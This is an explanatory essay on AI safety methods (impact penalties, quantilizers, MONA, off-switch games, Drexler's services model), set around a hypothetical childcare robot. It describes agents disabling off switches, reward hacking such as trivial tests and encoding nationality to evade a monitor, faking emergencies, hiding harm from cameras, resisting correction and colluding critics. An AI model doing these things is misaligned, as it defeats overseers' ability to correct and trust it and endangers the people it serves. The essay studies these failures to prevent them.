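Turner and colleagues generated their auxiliary goals at random rather than choosing sensible ones like these, and in one test five were enough to prevent the side effect. They took this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve very different goals tend to increase or decrease together, so preserving its ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals also preserves its ability to achieve many that nobody thought of.

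The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, even though nobody would object to the robot getting better at tidying. This is because a penalty on losses alone would not discourage the robot from disabling its off switch. If it expects its owner to switch it off, disabling the switch would improve its prospects for nearly every goal, which counts as a gain.

Relative reachability, an earlier measure by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, counts only losses. It penalises an agent for making situations unreachable that the agent could otherwise have brought about. If it breaks a vase, for instance, it can no longer reach any situation in which the vase is whole. Turner and colleagues compared the two measures with an ordinary learner in five small grid worlds, where the agent moves one square at a time.

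| Test | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal without wedging a crate in a corner | failed | passed | passed |
| Reach a goal without bumping into a person | failed | passed | passed |
| Leave the off switch alone | failed | failed | passed |
| Rescue a vase without putting it back to break | passed | failed | passed |
| Reach a goal without blocking a pallet on its way to a person | passed | passed | passed |

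The version of AUP that passed every test had a perfect model of its tiny world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned by trial and error failed the off-switch test. It compared acting now with waiting one step. Because it could still disable the switch after waiting, disabling it immediately seemed to change almost nothing.

The penalty's effect depends heavily on what it compares the world with. In the vase test, an agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase that is about to fall off a conveyor belt. If the penalty compares the world with one in which the agent never acted, the vase remaining unbroken counts as a side effect. With this comparison, the agent using relative reachability collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A childcare robot with the same flaw might catch Ruth as she fell downstairs, keep her safe until it had its reward at six, and then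 have a reason to undo the rescue. Comparing with the starting state avoids this but penalises ordinary change. Toddlers get hungry and dirty during an afternoon, so a robot could lower its penalty by preventing either.

AUP compares each action with doing nothing from that moment on, which solves the vase problem but leaves a worse one for childcare. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. That is reasonable in a factory, where a halted machine is rarely dangerous, but in a nursery doing nothing is neglect. Suppose Ruth is halfway up the stairs with a 5% chance of a fall that would hurt her. Carrying her down adds 0.05 to the expected reward. If carrying her also changes the robot's prospects on its auxiliary goals by a tenth of the scale, the penalty at *λ* = 0.67 is 0.067. This exceeds the gain, so the robot leaves her there. When Sam chokes, saving him changes the future far more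 than standing still, so the penalty is largest when the robot most needs to act.

Lowering *λ* to 0.1 would fix both examples, because the robot would then carry Ruth down and still not call the ambulance. It is hard to find a value that works for cases nobody has worked through. The measure also concerns what the robot could do, and many of the side effects parents care about hardly affect that. Frightening Ruth badly, for example, would barely change how well the robot could tidy, phone or drive.

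*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapted the idea for language models and adjusted the caution setting, *λ*, automatically. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a text adventure with labels for harm, lying, theft and similar acts. Five copies of a smaller model each scored the available moves on one ethical question, such as honesty. A move's penalty was the total difference between its scores and those of the mildest available move. *λ* rose after each violation and fell slightly after each harmless step, which steers the long-run violation rate towards a target the designer chooses.

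Without the penalty, the rate was 21.5%. With a target of 15%, it fell to 12.7%, and the player's reward was about the same, 55.5 points against 54.0. With a target of 5%, the rate fell to 6.2%, but the reward also fell, to 39.5 points. The method also stayed near its targets on a separate set of software repairs, though with the 5% target the agent completed only about half as many repairs as an unrestricted one.

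In a nursery, the mildest move is a better baseline than doing nothing, but someone has to know which move is mildest, and the guarantee assumes that this move does no harm. The controller also learns from violations after they happen. A maker could do that learning in simulation, but Overman and Bayati say that controlling a long-run rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes, and a child choking to death would be one.

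### Imitating good babysitters

A maker could also have the robot accept any plan with at least a 0.999 chance of success, rather than look for the best one. Economists call this satisficing. Ordinary care and the ambulance plan both meet this threshold, and the rule doesn't determine which one the robot chooses.

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an answer called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes. It starts from a base distribution, a list of possible actions with a probability for each, such as the probability that a person would do it. It ranks the actions by expected reward, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks from that fraction at random. With this human distribution, the robot imitates people if *q* is 1. As *q* shrinks towards zero, it approaches a maximiser that can choose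 only among things people sometimes do.

The method comes with a guarantee, and the argument is short. An action in the top fraction becomes at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, and every other action becomes impossible. So for any harm that costs something and never earns anything back,

expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected cost of the base distribution.

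This holds even if the designer never thought of the harm. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the benefit with a small example from chatbot training. A model gives one of three answers. Two are common, each with probability 0.49, and have true quality 0.9 and 0.6. The third has probability 0.02 and quality 0.4, but a flaw in the reward gives it the highest score, 0.64 against 0.62 for the best answer. A maximiser always gives the third answer, for a quality of 0.4, while imitation averages 0.74. A quantilizer with *q* at 0.5 gives the third answer only 4% of the time and the best answer otherwise, so it averages 0.88. At *q* = 0.02, though, it always gives the third answer, as the maximiser does.

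For a childcare robot, the base distribution would be the way good babysitters handle whole afternoons. Suppose, for illustration, that a good babysitter does something seriously harmful on one afternoon in 100,000. The table below shows the resulting limits on serious harm for a robot that quantilizes over whole afternoons. The last column covers a million such robots, each working 250 afternoons a year.

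| Carer | Chance of serious harm per afternoon | Serious harms in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Good babysitters | 1 in 100,000 | 2,500 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | at most 1 in 10,000 | at most 25,000 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.01 | at most 1 in 1,000 | at most 250,000 |

These figures are upper limits. The real ones could be much lower, even lower than the babysitters', because the robot picks afternoons that score well, and most afternoons on which a child gets hurt score badly. The limits matter for harms that the score misses. For a single family, a one in 10,000 chance of harm might be acceptable in exchange for noticeably better care, but a manufacturer that sells a million robots would have to consider 25,000 possible victims.

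The calculation also holds only if the harm one robot does is independent of what the others do. If one good babysitter in a thousand would call an ambulance on a given afternoon as a precaution, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 could do so on up to one afternoon in ten. A million such robots could then make up to 100,000 calls in a single afternoon. A sensible person might make any one of these calls, but together they would overwhelm the ambulance service.

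A robot also can't plan its whole afternoon at noon, because it doesn't yet know that Sam will find a grape. If it quantilizes afresh at each step, the guarantee weakens quickly. With *q* at 0.1, each of three unusual choices can become ten times as likely, and all three in a row a thousand times as likely. According to MIRI, Taylor had already shown that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*, a post on the Alignment Forum, extends the method to sequences of decisions, modeled as Markov decision processes (MDPs), assuming that the harm from each decision is independent of the others. Childcare often breaks that assumption. Leaving the stair gate open is harmless if the robot stays in the room, and leaving the room is harmless if the gate is shut, but doing both is dangerous.

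The robot's safety depends on the base distribution. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a version that treats all available options as equally likely, so a false emergency call would count as no more unusual than making lunch. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a good distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten one, where a random pick is very likely safe, and then raises the problem of finding a trustworthy heap. For everyday childcare, the distribution could reasonably come from the many people who do it well. There is no comparable source for emergencies, because few good babysitters have ever dealt with a choking child, so the robot would have to guess how they would act.

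*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the same idea to a reward signal that is sometimes wrong. The robot finds many situations with a high observed reward and picks one at random, which works if the reward is wrong in only a few of them. In a nursery it is wrong in many, because the robot could hide a bruise from the camera by turning the camera away, standing in front of it, drawing the curtains or dressing Sam in long sleeves.

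In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) tested quantilizers on learned systems with deliberately misleading rewards. In a hopping simulation, the reward was for leaning forward, so an ordinary learner leaned until it fell over. In the other two tests, a car had to get out of a valley and a player had to score at video pinball without trapping the ball. The quantilizers learned from between 380 and 3,835 recorded human attempts per game, and they beat the ordinary learner in all three. Compared with plain imitation of the same recordings, a quantilizer with *q* at 0.01 was much better at hopping, but quantilizers were somewhat worse in the other two games.

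For childcare, a quantilizer should be compared with imitation, because nobody would put a pure maximiser in charge of toddlers. In the post *When to use quantilization*, Carey explains that Taylor's guarantee requires the unmeasured effects of an action to be only harms. If they can also be large benefits, the guarantee no longer holds, because a quantilizer might discard the actions that brought those benefits and keep the harmful ones. Good babysitters do a lot of good that no score records, such as singing to a child who is almost asleep. Carey also warns that adding a bonus for resembling people gives no such protection, since the robot can still choose the same strange action every time.

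### Short-sighted training with human approval

The remedies so far change what the robot aims for when it acts. Google DeepMind researchers, with Shah as senior author, instead changed how training gives credit. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA* (short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"), start from the fact that ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with everything that follows from it:

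ordinary training: reward now + expected rewards later

MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval now

The overseer, who may be a person or another model, judges how useful the action looks for the rest of the job, and must do so without seeing the outcome.

Suppose that, during training, the robot pushes an armchair in front of the nursery camera at two o'clock, and Ruth falls off the sofa at three. No camera records the fall, so the robot ends the day with a better score. Ordinary training would then make the robot more likely to move the armchair again. In MONA, the reward for moving the armchair depends only on what the overseer thought of the move at two o'clock, so it is probably zero. The main attraction of the method is that the overseer doesn't need to have guessed why the robot moved the armchair.

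Farquhar and colleagues tested it in three settings. In one, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that almost any program would pass. The MONA model scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate, thorough set. In another setting, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them using only its summaries. The researchers had built the data so that the applicant's nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinary model learned to signal nationality through its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than those of an otherwise identical Welsh one. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality.

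The third setting was a grid world with a camera, much like the armchair case. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, but if it blocks the camera, it can push in two and score twice. The fully short-sighted agent did not block the camera, but agents were more likely to block it the further ahead they planned.

MONA has three main gaps. First, it does not stop the robot from getting undeserved reward through a single action. If a biscuit reliably stops Ruth crying and the overseer approves, the robot could still give her one every time she cries. Second, the overseer can be persuaded, because an action that merely looks sensible earns approval. Third, approval must not depend on results. When the researchers replaced the overseer's opinion with a simulation of what happened next, the loan model went back to hiding nationality. Parents and manufacturers would find it hard to keep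 results out of their approval, since they naturally judge childcare by how the children are at the end of the day.

Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend the method for current systems, partly because it gives up effective strategies that no overseer would have foreseen, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. This drawback seems smaller for childcare than for most jobs, because few parents would want a robot to use a new approach to nap time that no other parent would approve of, even if it worked.

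It is less clear whether a realistic overseer can do the job. The parents are out, so the overseer would normally be another model. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, revisited the camera grid world. In the original team's released data, ordinary training led to camera-blocking in 91.5% of runs. MONA with a perfect overseer led to none, and the agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect overseer with learned ones. The best of these also produced no camera-blocking, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Because cheating requires moving two boxes and this agent could hardly move one, the lack of cheating proves little. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, against roughly a million in the original, and mostly ran each setup once. Longer training might bring back either the skill or the cheating.

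### Uncertainty about what the parents want

A robot might also be safer if its maker gave it no fixed goal. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and colleagues including Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who co-wrote *Conservative Agency*, developed this idea as the assistance game. A person and a robot both aim to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what they are. The robot treats instructions, complaints and even a hand reaching for the off switch as evidence of those preferences. In a review of Russell's book *Human Compatible* for Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander gives the example of a robot that starts turning a dog into paperclips. When its owner shouts and lunges for the switch, the robot concludes that it is doing something its owner doesn't want and lets the owner turn it off.

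Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues modeled this in 2017 as the off-switch game. Let *U* be an action's value to the owner, which the robot does not know. If the robot acts at once, it gets the average of *U*, and if it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it proposes the action to an owner who never makes mistakes, the owner blocks it when *U* is negative, so the robot gets the average of whichever is larger, *U* or 0. That is at least as good as either of the other options.

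Suppose the robot wants to shut both children in the playroom while it cooks. It estimates an 80% chance that the parents would be happy with this, an outcome worth 10, and a 20% chance that they would be appalled, an outcome worth −30 (these numbers are invented too). Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so the robot asks.

The usual objection is that the robot's uncertainty shrinks as it learns. After enough afternoons with the same family, it may be 99.9% sure that the parents approve. Going ahead is then worth 9.96 and asking is worth 9.99. But if the parents, watching a jerky video on a phone, wrongly veto one good plan in a hundred, asking is worth only about 9.89. A robot that maximises this score then does better by not asking and, by the same reasoning, by ignoring the off switch. Yudkowsky calls this the problem of fully updated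 deference, in which a robot that has already learned everything it can from people learns nothing new from their objections.

If the robot knows what the parents want, this may be harmless, and one might even prefer a robot that ignores a mistaken veto. The danger is a robot that is confident but wrong about what they want. It can only learn preferences that its starting assumptions allow, and in 2018 Carey showed that a robot with the wrong assumptions can resist correction. Alexander takes an example from Russell's book in which a person values paperclips at 80 cents at weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. If the robot's assumptions rule out a value that depends on the day, it will not discover this pattern, however long it watches. If it instead considers every possibility, it learns only what this person wanted at 12:08 on one particular day. Parents' preferences are at least this complicated,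 since they may allow television when a child is ill and forbid it the next day.

A maker could program the robot never to become more than, say, 95% sure. But it would keep asking about things it had settled months ago, and parents who get forty messages an afternoon will stop reading them.

Researchers have had some success with assistance games in learned systems. *AssistanceZero* (2025), by Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues, trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft that had to work out which of a vast number of possible structures a player was trying to build. People who used it needed fewer actions to finish their buildings. This is evidence that such an assistant can be helpful, but it does not test whether one would accept being switched off.

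Soares described a more direct approach to the switch, which adjusts the reward so that the robot expects exactly the same score whether or not someone presses it. The robot then has no reason to prevent the press or provoke it. However, this makes the robot behave as if it were certain that nobody will ever press the switch. It would leave the switch alone, but it would also have no reason to prevent a software update that removed it.

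## Building the robot out of separate services

A deadline, a penalty for side effects and a stricter overseer all leave one system in charge of the whole afternoon. Drexler doubted that anyone needs such a system. His 2019 report grew out of documents he shared with AI safety researchers from 2016 onwards. Much of the discussion in them concerned the kind of machine that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014), a single agent that improves itself and acts on the world to reach its goals. Drexler thought this picture was based too closely on animals and people, which must keep themselves alive and learn from their own experience. AI systems come out of research and development, and people value them for particular jobs, such as translating a letter or steering a car.

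### How developers make a service

In the services model, a service delivers a bounded result to a client, using bounded resources in bounded time. The client can be a person or another program. In a self-driving car, for example, one component recognises objects on the road for another that plans the car's path.

To make a service, developers work out what the client wants, then design, train, test and release a system. They monitor how it performs in use and train the next version accordingly. In 2019 people still did most of this work, but programs could already search for better network designs and training settings among options that people had defined. Drexler expected automation to spread from there, one task at a time. If AI can come to do any human task, and AI research consists of human tasks, then AI can come to do all of AI research. Progress might become very fast, but no machine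 would have to rewrite itself. Fixed programs would build other fixed programs, and people could test each one before using it.

One of these tasks is to take a request for a new ability and build a service that has it. This gives the collection its general reach. No single job requires every ability, so no single system needs them all, as long as the collection can add whichever one is missing. Similarly, nobody in a city can do every job, but its colleges and employers can train someone for almost any job. The tools that build services are themselves services, so other services can improve them too.

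Drexler treated basic research differently from applications. In his view, people could set the aims of basic research and monitor it for problems without slowing it down, because a better training method has no direct effect on the world. Applications do affect the world directly, and human guidance is part of developing them because developers have to find out what people want before they can deliver it.

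### The robot as a set of services

Drexler's examples are mostly translation, driving and engineering design, but a manufacturer could follow the same steps for childcare. It would divide the afternoon into jobs and build a service for each, giving each one only the information and powers it needs. Here is one possible division, invented for illustration.

| Service | What it receives | What it can do |
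|---|---|---|
| Watching | All cameras and microphones | Report where each child is and how they seem |
| Lunch | Kitchen cameras, allergy list | Choose and prepare food |
| Play and naps | Reports from the watching service, the family's routines | Choose activities, settle a child |
| Movement | One short instruction at a time, touch sensors | Move the arms and wheels within force limits |
| First aid | Sound and video of a child in trouble | Give back blows, call an ambulance |
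| Door | Doorbell camera, photographs of relatives | Talk to visitors, but not let them in |
| Messages | Summaries of events | Contact the parents and nobody else |
| Checking | Each proposed action and its expected result | Allow it, block it or ask a parent |

The lunch service can have detailed information about what toddlers eat without being able to phone anyone or spend money. Drexler pointed out that such limits hold even if nobody understands a neural network's inner workings, because a component can't use or pass on information that never reached it. Developers can also see which other services a component calls on. Drexler's example is a system for organising food production that starts to call on services for making nerve poisons. A lunch service that requested the code to the front door would stand out in the same way.

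Dividing the work among services also makes some bad plans harder to form. A robot given one score for the whole afternoon, based on whether both children are unhurt at six o'clock, might fake an emergency to keep paramedics in the living room. In the table, only the first-aid service can call an ambulance, and the manufacturer would not judge that service on that outcome. But no single service handles hazards that overlap, such as a ring at the door while Sam is eating. Some part of the robot has to notice both, and researchers disagree about how general that part must be.

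If Ruth locks herself in the bathroom, no service in the table can open the door, so the robot tells her parents. The manufacturer's development service then collects similar cases from other homes, trains a lock-opening service and tests it on a few hundred kinds of lock. A person decides whether household robots should be able to open locks at all. If that person approves, every robot can then get a child out of a locked bathroom. The first time, though, Ruth has to wait for her parents, whereas a general-purpose learner would have got her out that afternoon.

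Much of the safety comes from the delay. If the development service could build a lock-opener in five minutes and release it without anyone's approval, the family would hardly notice the difference from a general-purpose learner, and the robot could pick up unplanned abilities just as easily. Manufacturers would have a commercial reason to shorten the delay.

### What stays fixed and what the fleet learns

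When the manufacturer releases a version, it freezes each service's learned parameters, its permissions and its force limits. Information specific to each home goes into a file that the parents can read and correct, such as the floor plan, a rash that a child had after eating egg, and the name of a toy rabbit. The robots send records of their work to the manufacturer, which trains the next version on all of them.

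Drexler took this arrangement from self-driving cars. If *N* machines share what they learn, they gather experience *N* times as fast as one machine, and each bears 1/*N* of the cost of training. Suppose the robot handles a certain dangerous situation badly, and the situation comes up once in 100,000 afternoons. A robot that works 250 afternoons a year and learns only from its own experience would meet it about once in 400 years. A fleet of a million robots would meet it about ten times a day. If the manufacturer could correct the fault immediately after the first case, any one family's chance of having that first case would be one in a million, which is Drexler's limit of 1/*N*.

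That limit holds only if the manufacturer corrects the fault promptly. If it needs thirty working days to find the cause, retrain the service, test it and release it, about 300 families will encounter the fault before it is fixed. Most parents could accept this if the fault involves spilt milk, but not if it involves choking. Shared learning also means that a million families send a company recordings of their children, which makes the Sharkeys' objection about privacy much more serious.

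### Where a person decides

Drexler thought people would hand over decisions that depend on speed and keep the ones they have time to think about. A long-term strategy can include very fast responses. Governments spend years revising plans for nuclear retaliation that would take minutes to carry out. Similarly, parents can't approve each blow to Sam's back while he is choking, but they can approve the procedure before they leave, along with rules about food, naps and visitors.

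For other questions that come up during the afternoon, Drexler proposed a model that predicts what people would approve of, trained on material such as news, fiction, legal cases and advice columns. If the model predicts that people would care about an action but can't predict whether they would approve, the robot asks the parents. This should spare them most of the messages, because few people would care about most of the robot's choices, such as which cup Ruth drinks from.

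A prediction of approval covers only the consequences that the planner predicts. The checking service would block a plan to fake an emergency, because the false call is part of the plan, as long as the planner describes the plan honestly. But it might allow the robot to mop the hall if no service has predicted that Ruth is about to run down it.

The way the robot asks the parents also matters. Suppose an hour in the garden is worth 8 to the family on average, even allowing for a wasps' nest by the fence. An honest message persuades the parents half the time, and one that leaves out the wasps persuades them nine times in ten. If the manufacturer trains the messages service on the results of its advice, the honest message scores 0.5 × 8 = 4 and the misleading one scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. Drexler proposed scoring advice on how things would go *if* the client accepted it. Both messages then score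 8, so hiding the wasps does not raise the score. Drexler warned, however, that competition could still favour systems whose advice people like to hear.

### Fixed skills, and Shah's caveat

The first safety argument starts from the difference between learning and competence. Drexler imagines an expert who takes a drug that blocks new long-term memories but can still solve problems brilliantly. Software developers routinely separate the two, though this is hard to do in people. The robot in the kitchen can therefore be exactly the version that passed the manufacturer's tests, and it won't change as it works.

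This assumes that a system with fixed parameters behaves in a fixed way. Shah, who summarized the services model soon after it appeared, thought the argument missed the usual worry, which is about systems that learn or plan while in use. Some training methods teach a system how to learn, so it keeps adapting after its parameters stop changing. Shah added that even a system trained in the ordinary way might keep adapting if it had an external memory and had learned to plan for itself.

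Suppose the play service can keep notes. On Monday it records that Sam stops crying when he holds the kitchen tongs, and on Tuesday that his parents come home early if they hear he has been crying. By Friday, the robot lets Sam hold the tongs all afternoon and doesn't tell his parents. The service's parameters haven't changed since Monday, but the manufacturer never tested a robot with those notes.

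Drexler's model offers a partial remedy, because developers can control what a system remembers. The manufacturer could erase the notes every evening, or allow only plain facts in the file that parents read. Erasing everything would make the robot a worse carer, since it would have to relearn each day how Sam likes to fall asleep. Neither measure prevents the robot from making plans within a single afternoon.

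### Optimisation as a limit

Drexler argued that stronger optimisation for a bounded task tends to make a system less dangerous, though many researchers had assumed the opposite. A racing car optimised for speed can't carry a busload of passengers. Likewise, if training penalises a service for the computation it uses, it removes abilities that don't help with the job. Drexler concluded that components optimised this way would have no spare computation for thinking about world domination.

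A skill survives this pressure if

chance of needing it × benefit when needed > cost of keeping it.

Suppose a robot loses 0.002 points per afternoon for each skill it keeps (all these numbers are invented). It never needs to trade shares, so that skill disappears. Opening bathroom locks is needed once in 1,000 afternoons and is worth 1 point, an average of 0.001 per afternoon, so that skill disappears too. Responding to choking is needed once in 100,000 afternoons, so that skill survives only if the manufacturer values it at more than 200 points. The penalty removes rarely used skills whether they are dangerous or vital, so somebody has to set the point values with care.

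Optimisation also removes only behaviour that uses resources without improving the score. Turning the camera away from a bruise takes almost no effort and improves the score if visible bruises count against it, so harder optimisation makes this behaviour more likely. Drexler's argument requires a penalty for unintended effects, which brings back the problem of measuring them. The argument also holds only if a separate specialist system is cheaper than an existing general one.

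### Rewards and goals

Drexler argued that reward belongs to the training process, although discussions of AI risk often treat a trained system as something that wants its reward. A training program uses the score to adjust the system's parameters, and once developers release the system, it no longer receives a score. When DeepMind researchers trained agents on many Atari games at once, they had to keep rescaling each game's points to make them useful as training signals. This would not be necessary if the points were amounts of something the agents valued. One copy of a system may also learn from what other copies did, which makes it even harder to say whose reward it is.

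So a childcare robot that lost points in training whenever a child cried need not try to protect its score once it is at work. It has learned tendencies that used to score well. But those tendencies can include goals, and as Byrnes argued about lying, several different goals can fit the same training record. The argument therefore shows that a system need not seek its reward, but leaves open what it does seek. Drexler made no stronger claim, and warned about a system trained to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts and able to act on the internet. Such a system could bet that a company's shares would fall, then crash a power grid to bring the price down.

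### Bounded goals and the wider system

Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in conversation that even a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess could lead a machine to turn everything within reach into chess computers. Drexler accepted that many goals lead to instrumental goals, such as gathering resources, but only if the original goals concern an indefinite future. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and gathering resources for next year would only slow it down. Drexler thought nearly all practical tasks are bounded in this way, or could be. Bostrom had argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent system can have a bounded goal.

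As Shah conceded to Ngo, a bounded goal protects people only if the system lacks the means to do something drastic in the time it has. Dividing the robot into services helps because the movement service, for instance, works on instructions that last a few seconds and can't use money or influence. But the part that plans the day still has a goal that lasts until six.

Drexler also expected the pull towards survival and growth to appear in the system as a whole, even if no component had it. Software that customers like stays in use, and companies that sell it gain more resources. Drexler called these tendencies "tropisms", a biologist's word for growth towards something, such as a plant bending towards light. A manufacturer that drops whichever robots parents stop using will be left with robots that families find hard to give up, even if no robot has that as a goal. To illustrate a risky human-like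 skill, Drexler cited the chatbot XiaoIce, whose training rewarded both emotional support and longer conversations.

Drexler acknowledged that there is no sharp boundary between safe services and a dangerous agent, and that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. The report calls for more research on how to prevent this. The model also does not stop someone from deliberately using the services to build a dangerous agent.

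### What language models changed

A month after the report came out, OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early language model. When Drexler looked back in 2023, the general picture seemed to have held up well, because companies were selling AI as services and using AI to help train more AI. But Drexler had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and give advice, and developers then specialised it through fine-tuning or just instructions.

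This reverses the 2019 plan for building the childcare robot, which was to start with narrow parts and add to them. Now the manufacturer would start with a general model that can already answer questions about locks, medicines and money, and try to confine it to the job. The lunch service and the door service could be two copies of the same model with different instructions. Drexler wrote in 2019 that abilities far from a system's task would be reliably absent. A service built from a language model has those abilities and lacks only the access to use them, so the permissions in the table matter much more.

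Drexler had also argued that one system with every ability would be much more complicated to build than a collection of services. In 2023 he conceded that language models had significantly weakened this argument, though they had not settled the matter. General agents now looked easier to build, and likely to be built, even if services made them less necessary. Drexler had already thought in 2019 that somebody would build them unless others prevented it, so his view had changed mainly on how hard they would be to build.

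Drexler was reassured that models had learned a great deal about the world by reading, with far less trial and error than researchers had expected. They could also predict what people would approve of, much as he had hoped. But a prompt could lead a model to play the part of an AI that plans to conquer the world. And a robot benefits less than a chatbot from learning by reading, because it can't learn to lift a struggling toddler that way.

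### Open agencies

In February 2023 Drexler proposed an "open agency" as an alternative to one opaque agent that sets its own goals, makes plans in private and carries them out. Some models propose several different plans, and others criticise and compare them to help people choose. Most plans never get past the proposal stage. Separate agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule, while further systems check the results. The model that proposes a plan must write it down in a form that other components can act on, and people can reject any plan that is poorly explained.

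Suppose Ruth starts waking at five every morning. One model might suggest a later bedtime, a darker room or a shorter nap at the weekend, and two others look for problems with each suggestion. The parents choose to try the darker room for a week, the robot closes the curtains, and another model reports how Ruth slept.

The services are divided by role, and Drexler said explicitly that the same very capable model could fill every role. This protects people because no single role combines forming a plan, approving it, carrying it out and reporting on it. By June 2025, in the newsletter *AI Prospects*, Drexler had counted the general model among the specialists, since "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role."

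If the critics are also AI systems, they might side with the planner. Drexler argued in 2019 that such collusion is fragile if there are many critics with different training and information, if any one of them can expose a bad plan, and if none remembers earlier rounds. Copies of one general model differ less than he assumed. In 2023 he suggested making them differ through further training and different prompts. A manufacturer could also give them different evidence, so that one critic watches the video of Ruth's afternoon while another reads only the robot's account of it.

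Drexler's design suits planning childcare better than providing it. Drexler wrote that a single agent may be efficient and unproblematic for narrow tasks with fast decisions, such as driving or playing board games, and intended open agencies for jobs like building a factory or developing a drug. Minding toddlers requires decisions as fast as a driver's, but a driver mostly steers and brakes, while a carer cooks, restrains children, talks to strangers and decides when to call for help. If Ruth is climbing the stairs, there is no time to compare proposals. A single fast agent would probably still look after the children, within limits set by an open agency.

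### Why a capable system might want nothing

Drexler (2025) argued in *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything* that AI systems by default have "responsive agency", meaning they apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role, rather than pursuing aims of their own. Evolution gave animals a drive to stay alive because those that failed to survive left no descendants. Developers keep the parameters that reduce errors on training tasks and the designs that learn well, and neither choice rewards a particular copy for continuing to exist. A fleet of robots that share what they learn fits this account, because the knowledge remains when any one robot is scrapped.

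The title overstates the essay's argument. Drexler accepted that AI systems can pursue goals and even try to preserve themselves, and listed ways this could happen, including reinforcement learning in an environment, imitation of the people whose writing a model learned from, designs that maintain a goal over time, and economic pressure on companies and their AI. Drexler expected these to be easier to correct than a drive like an animal's because they depend on how people build and use the systems. In January 2026 Drexler revised the essay under the title *The Resource Frame* and added a list of claims it does not make, including that capable AI is automatically safe.

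In *The Resource Frame*, Drexler also argued that someone who thinks danger is inevitable has to show that it arises in every sufficiently capable AI, whereas he has to show only that some designs avoid it. That is a fair answer to a claim of inevitability, but parents need to know whether their particular robot is one of the safe designs. A childcare robot would come close to every item on Drexler's list. It would probably practise in simulated homes, copy human carers and pursue one goal for six hours, and a company would sell it for profit. Drexler noted that robots increasingly learn from human demonstrations, though these usually cover only short episodes, not a whole afternoon with toddlers.

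Drexler's main worry in both versions was the harm that systems can do by pleasing people. *The Resource Frame* compares AI development to the breeding of domestic animals. People kept the dogs they found useful and appealing, and adult dogs now keep some of their puppyish looks. Social media feeds were similarly selected for holding people's attention, and Drexler blames them for addiction and polarisation. Childcare robots would be selected by parents, who would judge them mostly by whether the house was quiet and the evening report was cheerful.

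## Whether something general must coordinate the services

The eight services in the invented robot share one pair of arms, so some part of the robot has to decide which service uses them. That part, the coordinator, also splits up the job, calls services and combines their results. Most of its decisions are easy. If lunch is ready while Ruth is building a tower, lunch can wait five minutes, and the manufacturer could cover such cases with a list of priorities.

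### Sam chokes while Ruth runs outside

Suppose Sam starts choking on a piece of apple just as Ruth opens the back door and runs towards the street. The first-aid service requests control of the robot's arms, while the watching service reports that Ruth will reach the street in 25 seconds. Any sensible list of priorities puts choking first.

The list can be wrong. Suppose clearing Sam's windpipe takes 60 seconds and fetching Ruth takes 20. Each second of waiting adds 0.1 percentage points to Sam's risk of serious harm, and each second alone beside the traffic adds 1 point to Ruth's. If the robot helps Sam first, Ruth is in the street for at least 35 seconds, which adds at least 35 points to her risk. If it fetches Ruth first, Sam waits 20 seconds, which adds 2 points to his. A small program could make this comparison, and it would be a narrow system because it only adds up risks that other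 services have estimated.

Most parents would instead grab Sam, run to the door with him, shout at Ruth to stop, and start the back blows where they could see both children. No service in the robot would propose this. The first-aid service covers choking, and the watching service tracks where the children are. To come up with the parents' plan, a component would have to take into account that back blows work just as well on the doorstep, that the robot can move fast while carrying Sam, and that Ruth sometimes stops when someone shouts. That takes a broad understanding of the situation, whereas a narrow service could choose between the two orders.

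The coordinator also has more power than any service it calls. The lunch service can't phone anyone, but the coordinator can have the messages service contact the parents and the first-aid service call an ambulance. Together, the services can do everything the robot can do, and the coordinator can call all of them. If its goal is to have two unhurt children at six o'clock, it could again fake an emergency to fill the house with paramedics. The manufacturer can make this harder by having the first-aid service judge from its own video whether a child is choking, instead of relying on the coordinator's report. But then the first-aid service might also reject a true warning, for example if Sam is choking behind the sofa, where the cameras can't see him.

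### Ngo's dilemma and Soares's

Richard Ngo had raised this problem in general terms in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), after several conversations with Drexler. His main objection was that services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a single unified agent.

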